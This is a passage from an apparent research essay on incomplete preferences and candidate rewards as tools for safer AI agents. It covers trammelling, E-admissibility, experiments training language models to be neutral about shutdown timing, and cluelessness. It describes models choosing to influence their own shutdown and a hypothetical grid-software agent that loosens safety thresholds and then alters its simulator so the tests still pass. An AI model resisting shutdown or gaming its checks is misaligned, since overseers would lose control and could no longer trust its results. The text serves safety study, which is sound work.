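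Petersen denies that incompleteness alone makes agents choose dominated strategies. An agent following DSM never chooses a dominated plan, so no contract can offer it a plan that is better by its own original preferences. The friends gain from their contract because they were judging each swap separately.

### The dispute over trammelling

Even without a contract, an agent's past choices might also narrow its later ones until it acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. He and Eric Chen argue that it does not arise when the agent knows what choices it may face. They imagine a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it ever preferred hay. Both plans were permissible at the start, and the mule is carrying out the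 one it picked.

Wentworth replied in a comment that this argument only moves the trammelling to the first moment, when the agent picks a plan. From then on, the agent behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. If some plans involve keeping a shutdown button from being pressed, knowing that the agent could have picked a different one doesn't help the operators.

Petersen answered that permissibility at the start shows which outcomes the agent is willing to exchange for one another. An agent that picks B over A+ today might pick A+ if it faced the same choice tomorrow, so we cannot treat it as preferring B. He agreed that permissibility alone does not make an agent accept shutdown.

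For an agent unsure of its reward, Wentworth's concern seems more important. If the developers meant smiles and the agent picks a long plan that pursues clicks at the expense of smiles, it helps them little that the opposite plan was equally permissible. Inertia also narrows later choices, as the offers of (5, 1) and (1, 5) showed, but an agent that follows it never gives up gains it has already made under either candidate.

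Petersen accepts that trammelling can happen when the agent meets options it had not foreseen, and proves a limit on it. The proof assumes that comparability is transitive, so that if x is comparable with y and y with z, then x is comparable with z. Dominance between lists of values does not generally satisfy this, since (5, 1) and (1, 5) are both comparable with (0, 0) but not with each other.

### Seidenfeld's argument for E-admissibility

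A theory can depart from expected utility by dropping either the independence axiom or the requirement that preferences form a complete ordering. Maximin drops independence, while Levi's theory, which uses E-admissibility, drops the ordering requirement. Seidenfeld (1988) argued in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”* that dropping independence leads to incoherent choices over time, and that Levi's theory avoids this.

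An example with the earlier options shows how maximin can go wrong. The agent can take C, worth (3, 3), or toss a fair coin to choose between A and B. After the toss, it can carry out the selected action or switch to D, worth (1, 1).

Following the coin is worth (4, 4), so a maximin agent prefers that plan to C. But once the coin has selected A or B, the agent compares that option's worst case of -2 with D's 1 and switches to D. If the agent foresees this, it takes C at the start and gives up a plan that is better under both candidates.

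E-admissibility permits the agent to follow the coin throughout. That plan is best at the start under any mixture that gives candidate 1 a weight between 1/4 and 3/4, and after the toss, taking the action the coin selected is still best under those mixtures. More generally, if a plan is best under some mixture, continuing it is also best under that mixture at every later point the agent might reach, because a better continuation would have improved the original plan. An E-admissible plan therefore remains E-admissible for as long as the agent follows it.

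This does not protect an agent that uses a different mixture at each step. After the coin selects A, D is best if candidate 1's weight is at most 1/4, and after it selects B, D is best if the weight is at least 3/4. E-admissibility therefore permits switching to D in both cases. Switching both times yields (1, 1), which is worse than C under both candidates. Levi's security test would require these switches, because D's worst case is better than that of A or B. In this example, the agent can rely on E-admissibility only if it also keeps to its plan.

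*What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) concludes that the crux of Seidenfeld's argument is how to model future choices when the agent is indifferent between the branches. It describes this version of the argument as much more persuasive than the one critics had attacked, but also discusses ways to resist it.

### Can developers train preference gaps?

Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to stop agents from resisting shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. It would then have no reason to give anything up to run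 for longer.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can produce this behaviour. Its agents collected coins in small grid worlds. In the main example, a run ended after four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The best coin the agent could reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

The researchers grouped runs of the same world into series and gave a smaller reward for lengths that the agent had already chosen often. For a coin of value c in run i, the reward was

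λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where N is how many times the agent has already chosen that length in the series, k is the number of available lengths and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. They set λ to 0.9. If the first ten runs were all short, another short run earns 0.59 times the basic reward c/m, while a long one earns 1.69 times as much. The agent could not tell the runs in a series apart, so it could not simply alternate. The best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

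After 131,072 runs, ten agents trained in this way had an average neutrality of 0.9945, where the maximum of 1 means choosing each length half the time. Ten agents with an ordinary reward averaged 0.199 and almost always pressed the button. The two groups were closer in usefulness, the share of available coins collected given the chosen length, and scored 0.900 and 0.936 respectively. In another world, the researchers fixed one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other.

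*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language models were trained on 2,048 prompts, each of which offered a better and a worse result for each of a short and a long trajectory. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, Qwen's neutrality rose from 0.009 to 0.998 and Llama's from 0.709 to 0.999. Both models almost always chose the better result for the length they picked.

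A harder test checked whether the models would sacrifice quality to postpone shutdown. In one prompt, a speech would score 4 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late, and the chance of a late shutdown was 40%. The model could raise this chance to 70%, but the scores would fall to 3 and 8. This change raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late. The original scores therefore dominate the new ones, and a neutral model should leave the chance at 40%.

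| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62, 0.30 | 59%, 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42, 0.23 | 53%, 0% |

The training prompts included no uncertain shutdown times, so this is evidence that the behaviour generalises. But the models still gave substantial probability to influencing shutdown. Llama also became reluctant to influence it even when doing so would have improved the score for every length, which suggests it had partly learned to avoid such actions altogether.

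Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the usefulness score leaves out the coins an agent loses by choosing run lengths at random instead of always extending its run. This loss grows without limit as the longer run offers more coins. In the first grid world, an agent that splits its runs evenly and takes the best coin each time averages 2.5 per run instead of 3. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and plan to test whether agents that won't give anything up to influence shutdown can still be useful in that sense.

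All these gaps concern how long a trajectory lasts, not which reward is correct. The grid-world agents' success was measured only in coins, and the researchers could easily observe the length of each run. To train a similar gap between clicks and smiles, developers would need situations in which clicks and smiles diverge, and if they could recognise those situations, they could tell the agent which of the two they meant. The method also teaches the agent to choose at random between options it doesn't rank. Given A and B, it would nag people about half the time, whereas an inert agent would keep its default.

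## Open-ended environments: new options, new candidates and unforeseen consequences

The agents in these experiments chose from short lists of options that researchers wrote in advance. The earlier examples also fixed the candidate rewards and the consequences of each option. A deployed agent will meet options that nobody listed, features that were correlated in training but no longer are, and effects that nobody predicted. These changes affect the decision rules in different ways.

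### Each new candidate can only remove approval

Let S be the set of available options that every candidate approves in place of the default d:

S = {x : vᵢ(x) > vᵢ(d) for i = 1, …, n}.

If a designer adds candidate n + 1, each option has to pass one more test, vₙ₊₁(x) > vₙ₊₁(d). The new approved set is the part of S that passes, so the approved set either shrinks or stays the same. It stays the same if, for example, the new candidate is a mixture of the old ones.

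The same argument applies to any pair of options. A new candidate can stop one option from dominating another, but it can't make an option dominant over another. An option that was maximal therefore remains maximal, and an option that was best under one of the old candidates is still best under that candidate. A discovery that makes an inert agent more reluctant to act leaves more options open to an agent that follows maximality or E-admissibility.

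An inert agent may also switch to an option it had rejected. In the table of five options, with doing nothing as the default, it chooses C, worth (3, 3), over D, worth (1, 1). Suppose a third candidate rewards saving people's time and scores C at -1 and D at 1. C no longer has every candidate's approval, so the agent chooses D.

### How quickly agreement can run out

Suppose options differ in n measurable features, such as clicks, smiles and minutes of people's time, and each candidate is a weighted sum of these features. A departure from the default is then a direction in n-dimensional space, and each candidate approves half of all directions. Now draw N candidates independently at random, so that each list of weights is as likely as its exact opposite. J. G. Wendel proved in 1962 that, leaving aside coincidences such as two identical candidates, the probability that at least one direction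 has every candidate's approval is

2^(1−N) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, n−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

The proof counts the regions into which the candidates divide the space. For each candidate, a flat boundary through the origin separates the directions it approves from those it opposes. Together the N boundaries create twice as many regions as the sum in brackets, and each region has its own pattern of approval and opposition, out of 2^N conceivable patterns. Because each candidate is as likely as its opposite, every pattern is equally likely to occur in some region. The chance that all candidates approve some direction is therefore the number of regions divided by 2^N.

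This is also the chance that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than n heads. With ten features, it falls as follows.

| Number of random candidates | Chance that some direction has unanimous approval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.0005 |

The chance is always one half when there are twice as many candidates as features.

If no direction of change is an improvement under every candidate reward, no option can dominate another. An inert agent then keeps its default whatever it is offered, while maximality permits every option. E-admissibility over all mixtures also permits every option, because some mixture of the candidates gives every option the same value, by a separation argument like the earlier ones.

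Even if an approved direction exists, the agent may have no option in that direction. Each random candidate has a 50% chance of approving a given option, so the chance that 20 of them all approve it is about one in a million. The number of available options would have to double with each new candidate to keep the expected number of approved options constant.

### Why shared training data help

Real candidates agree more often than random ones because they all fit the same training data. If the data show that the developers preferred one outcome to another, every candidate that fits the data ranks the preferred outcome higher. All of them therefore rank a change in that direction as an improvement, however many candidates the designer adds. In Armstrong's example, an increase in both clicks and smiles is such a change. If the rewards are weighted sums of features and the data contain no errors,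 some changes will always rank as improvements under every candidate.

The agent's options can still become very narrow. If the agent admits every weighted sum that fits the comparisons, Farkas's lemma implies that a change has unanimous approval only if it is a sum of positive multiples of improvements in the data. Such an agent could combine those improvements in new proportions but do little else. It would not approve of more clicks with the same number of smiles unless the data implied that they were better.

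A designer who samples only a limited number of candidates will see more agreement than this. Suppose each candidate is a shared reward plus random noise, and that for a particular change the shared part is three times the standard deviation of the noise. The change is then an improvement under any given candidate with probability 99.87%. It is an improvement under all of forty candidates about 95% of the time, but under all of a thousand only about 26% of the time.

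### Offers that take the agent by surprise

For an inert agent, adding an option never removes another option's approval, because approval depends only on how an option compares with the default. Under maximality, by contrast, a new option can rule out old ones. For example, A and D are both permitted when they are the only options, but adding C rules out D.

In Bewley's strictest version of inertia, an alternative counts as a surprise only if the person had assigned zero probability to its appearing. Any new plan the person adopts becomes the reference point for the next surprise. Bewley doesn't consider it irrational to be surprised, since a false assumption is irrational only if the person had good reason to doubt it.

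An agent in an open-ended environment has good reason to doubt that its list of options is complete. For such cases, Bewley proposes loose inertia. Under this rule, someone who has not planned how to react to a new alternative uses it only if it is an improvement as judged when they become aware of it. The rule covers alternatives that the person would have given some probability if they had thought of them.

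Bewley also sketches a more formal version. At each point, the person solves a simplified model of their situation using a rule of thumb that produces a plan for any such model. If another plan dominates the one the rule produces, they switch to a rule that produces a dominating plan. Otherwise they keep the rule they have. He doubts that powerful computers would make this unnecessary, because "the limiting factor is imagination, not computational capacity".

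### What it costs to ignore an unlikely offer

The earlier insurance example, in which a person borrows against a future income of 3 or 5, shows that loose inertia can lead to a mistake. Bewley measures the utility of spending x as log(1 + x). If π is the probability of the low income, which the person puts between 1/6 and 1/3, the expected utility of borrowing b is

log(1 + b) + π log(4 − b) + (1 − π) log(6 − b).

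At b = 2, borrowing slightly more changes this at a rate of 1/12 − π/4. The rate is zero when π is 1/3, so 2 is the best amount to borrow under that probability. Therefore, without insurance, no other plan dominates borrowing 2.

When the two-for-one insurance becomes available, buying a small amount of cover, a, changes expected utility by about a(5π − 1)/8. This is a gain of a/12 if π is 1/3 but a loss of a/48 if π is 1/6, so the person declines.

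The better plan was to borrow a small extra amount ε at the start and buy ε of cover if the offer arrived (probability α). The table shows the gain per unit of ε.

| | π = 1/6 | π = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance becomes available | 1/48 | 1/12 |
| Insurance does not become available | 1/24 | 0 |

The overall gain is the average of the two rows, with weights α and 1 − α. However small α is, this average is positive at both ends of the range. It changes linearly with π, so it is also positive everywhere in between.

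The loss from this mistake can be small. If the offer has a 1% chance of arriving and π is 1/3, the best change of this kind is to borrow about 0.0035 more, which raises expected utility by about 1.5 millionths. For small α, this gain is roughly proportional to α².

The example also depends on the original plan being best at one end of the range. If the person had chosen the best plan for a probability in the middle, any extra borrowing would have looked worse under the higher probabilities, and a sufficiently unlikely offer could not have made up for it. Bewley considers restricting people to plans that are best for a middle probability, but notes that this can conflict with inertia, because sometimes the only undominated plan that dominates the starting point is best under a probability near the edge of the set. An agent with candidate rewards faces the same problem if the only acceptable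 improvement on its default is a plan that strongly favours one candidate.

### Consequences too distant to trace

Bewley's borrower knows what the insurance does once it is on offer, but people often don't know this much about their options. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) compares donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children at about $7,500 per wish, with donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the nets achieve something as good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. The choice seems easy for a donor who wants to do as much good as possible.

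But saving lives also has indirect effects. The evidence is mixed on whether preventing child deaths raises or lowers the population, since parents may respond by having fewer children. A larger population might put more strain on the environment or produce more inventions, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives.

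If a donation has a direct benefit g and changes the probability of an event with stakes V by between −δ and δ, its expected value ranges from g − δV to g + δV. The donation dominates doing nothing only if g is greater than δV. Bostrom's estimate implies that V is at least 10¹⁶ lives, so a possible increase in extinction risk of one part in 10¹⁶ is enough to offset one life saved.

Mogensen argues that some reasonable probability distributions therefore favour Make-A-Wish, in which case maximality permits either donation. He acknowledges he can't prove the distributions should differ so widely and appeals to intuition instead. He is inclined to believe the usual recommendations of effective altruists, who favour the malaria charity, but says he can't defend them with a decision theory that adequately accounts for the uncertainty.

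With only two options, E-admissibility gives the same answer, but with more it may exclude Make-A-Wish. If bed nets do badly under a distribution because it predicts a harmful rise in population, funding family planning might do better than Make-A-Wish under that distribution. If every worry about bed nets had a remedy of this kind, Make-A-Wish would not be best under any distribution, so E-admissibility would exclude it. Mogensen doubts that we can identify such remedies reliably, because they have uncertain side effects too.

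An agent with candidate rewards faces this problem on top of its doubts about the reward. If it pairs every candidate with every plausible forecast, each option has one value for each pair. A new hypothesis about consequences then acts like a new candidate. It can reduce the number of approved options but cannot increase it.

### Freezing and permitting almost anything

If most actions are incomparable with doing nothing, an inert agent with that default does nothing. It would keep the money instead of giving it to either charity. An agent following maximality could donate to either charity, keep the money, or perhaps do something that looks plainly harmful, as long as it turns out well under some forecast.

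More evidence may not settle which option is better. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) describes someone who can't say whether pausing AI development would increase or reduce existential risk, and who gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter in favour of a pause. If the number rises to 40,000, the case for a pause becomes slightly stronger under every probability distribution the person considers, but some of them still favour not pausing. Research that settles only the easier parts of the question can leave the person just as undecided.

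In a later essay, DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, extends the problem to consequences that nobody has thought of. The argument has three premises:

- To prefer one action on impartial grounds, we need to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
- If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no basis for this expectation.
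- Our understanding of any action's consequences across the whole cosmos is in fact that coarse.

So nobody has an impartial reason to prefer one action to another. DiGiovanni rejects the common response that the unknown effects cancel out, because not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance. Discovering one new effect should also change what we expect of those still undiscovered, which would upset any exact balance.

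DiGiovanni suggests that this conclusion, which many people would take as evidence against maximality, may instead show that impartial consequentialism is too ambitious. It asks people to compare the total effects of their actions on everyone, forever. If nobody has enough information for that comparison, a rule that gives a clear answer must be basing it on something else. People can still choose on other grounds, such as avoiding dishonesty or acting compassionately.

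This is a good defence against the complaint that maximality leaves too many options unranked. It doesn't answer the complaint that a single outlying distribution can block a comparison, a problem trimmed maximality is meant to fix. Trimming would not help much here, because distributions throughout the set disagree about distant effects. The defence is also little help to someone relying on an AI agent, who needs the agent to behave well whether or not the rule is to blame for its lack of guidance.

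### Limiting what the agent has to judge

DiGiovanni's diagnosis suggests a remedy: developers can give an agent a much narrower task than improving the whole future. He thinks people can trust their comparisons at a given scale if they understand the relevant mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. A delivery robot may meet both conditions for getting a parcel to a door without hitting anyone, but not for predicting the delivery's effects on the next century.

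A related approach keeps the wider goal but sets aside the consequences about which one is clueless. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of probabilities to develop two theories of this kind. In Mogensen's example, one would ignore the effects on extinction and compare the direct benefits, which favour the bed nets.

Removing these effects shortens each option's list of values, so an inert agent approves options more often. This is dangerous because every candidate now omits the same effects. Suppose nagging people raises both clicks and smiles this month but drives them away next year. If the designer limits all the candidates to one month, nagging scores higher on every one of them and the agent approves it. Limiting what the agent judges is therefore safer if the designer also limits its powers, so that it can't do much outside that area. For example,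 the robot can more safely ignore the next century if it can only deliver parcels.

### When the default changes value

An agent can also lose its protection without any new options or candidates, because the results of its default may change. Suppose its default is the ordinary, helpful conversation C, worth (3, 3). No other option in the table dominates C, so the agent keeps it. Then the company changes its products, and the agent's familiar advice becomes misleading. C is now worth (-3, -3), while the other options keep their values.

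Every other option now dominates the default, as with the earlier default worth (-20, -20). An agent that has followed inertia correctly throughout may therefore start nagging people, even though A is no better than before.

Drift can also undo the guarantee that a series of approved changes never ends below the starting point. An agent might move from (0, 0) to an option worth (2, 2), see that option's value fall to (-5, -5), and then accept one worth (-4, -4). Both swaps were improvements when the agent made them.

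Adding a fixed baseline, as suggested earlier for the door example, doesn't help here. With C's original values of (3, 3) as the baseline, A, B and D would all fail, and the agent would go on giving bad advice. The agent would do better to treat a sharp fall in its default's value as a reason to ask for a new default. That works only if the value falls under the candidates. If they reward only clicks and smiles, it may not fall even when the advice has become wrong.

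### When the true reward is missing

Inertia protects people only from harms that lower at least one candidate reward, but the true reward need not be one of the candidates. Suppose that all the rewards are weighted sums of features and that some change in the features raises every candidate reward. By Farkas's lemma, every change that raises all the candidates also raises the true reward if and only if the true reward is a mixture of them, up to a change of scale. An agent whose candidate rewards are clicks and smiles is therefore safe if its developers want some combination of the two, but not if they also care about privacy.

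Adding candidate reward functions covers more possible true rewards, but it leaves fewer changes that are improvements under every candidate. In Wendel's random model, when no direction of change is an improvement under every candidate, mixtures of the candidates cover every possible weighted sum of the features. The agent then makes no harmful changes, because the rule doesn't allow it to make any changes.

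Candidate rewards can agree on a dangerous action. In an example from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its developers reward it for reducing outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages occur because sensors trigger protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its software still passes the tests. These changes could cause a catastrophic blackout. If we treat the outage count and the test results as separate candidate rewards, the changes score well on both, so the agent has no disagreement to report.

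Marklund and colleagues also prove a result about agents that maximise a single fixed reward. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies between two benchmarks. The upper benchmark, V₀, is the best expected performance of a policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. The lower benchmark depends on the performance of a capable agent that maximises a reward chosen without such information. They argue that this agent would do worse than an untrained one because it would competently rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose.

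Their Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected performance reaches V†, its reward must contain at least

(1/p) × D(V†, q)

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. The lower benchmark, q, equals the mean performance under the best uninformed reward plus half the standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between coins that land heads with probabilities V† and q. The factor 1/p appears because the designer has to identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can probably reach one of them.

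The size of this requirement depends heavily on the assumptions. With V† = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome provides no information about the reward of any other. A second theorem assumes instead that the agent generalises perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes, so p becomes the chance of reaching a cluster. The requirement could be small if some broad clusters, such as the outcomes in which the grid keeps running, are easy to reach in most environments.

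An inert agent does not maximise a fixed reward and can keep its default, so these theorems don't show that it will cause a catastrophe. In the grid example, a highly capable agent that does nothing leaves the grid as its operators already run it. But the theorems apply to some ways of choosing among approved options. If each policy has one certain outcome, an agent that picks the option with the highest minimum score is maximising a single reward, which gives each outcome the lowest score that any candidate gives it. An inert agent that uses this method as its second stage makes the same choice if that option dominates the default.

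Keeping several candidate rewards doesn't add information about the true reward either, because the candidates are all derived from the same bits the developers supplied. It may still help, since disagreement among the candidates can prevent the agent from acting where that information is insufficient.

Marklund and colleagues' third theorem supports limiting what an agent can do. They model an agent that gains from a higher reward but is penalized for departing from the best uninformed policies. If those policies sometimes differ in true value, some combination of reward and penalty strength allows the agent to do better than V₀, however little information the designer can convey. The theorem proves only that such a combination exists, so the designer still has to find it.

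### How far feedback restores action

Feedback that eliminates a candidate has the opposite effect of adding one. It removes a test that options must pass, so the approved set can grow but not shrink. Whether the agent becomes more active over time depends on whether people settle questions faster than new ones arise.

Suppose a feature splits into two and each candidate could follow either half. The list of candidates doubles, and one well-chosen question about which half matters can cut it back to its original size. Ten such splits turn one candidate into 1,024, and ten correct answers can bring the number back to one. If features split faster than the agent gets answers, the list keeps growing, and the earlier limits on the number of questions no longer apply because they assume a fixed list.

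When the true reward is missing, people have to add a candidate instead. The grid's operators might notice the loosened thresholds and tell the agent that safety margins matter in themselves. The new candidate would block similar changes in future, but the correction comes too late if the first change has already caused a blackout. Marklund and colleagues assume in their proofs that the designer specifies the reward once, before the agent learns about its environment. They suggest that people could comment on what the agent does, and that the agent could ask about outcomes and learn from its surroundings what people want, but they leave open when these updates would prevent a catastrophe.

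Feedback helps least with distant consequences, because the people answering the agent's questions know as little about them as it does. Nobody can tell an agent that distributes bed nets how its work will affect the population in two hundred years, but the people it consults can tell it that its job is to get the nets to the right villages and that somebody else will decide whether the programme should continue.
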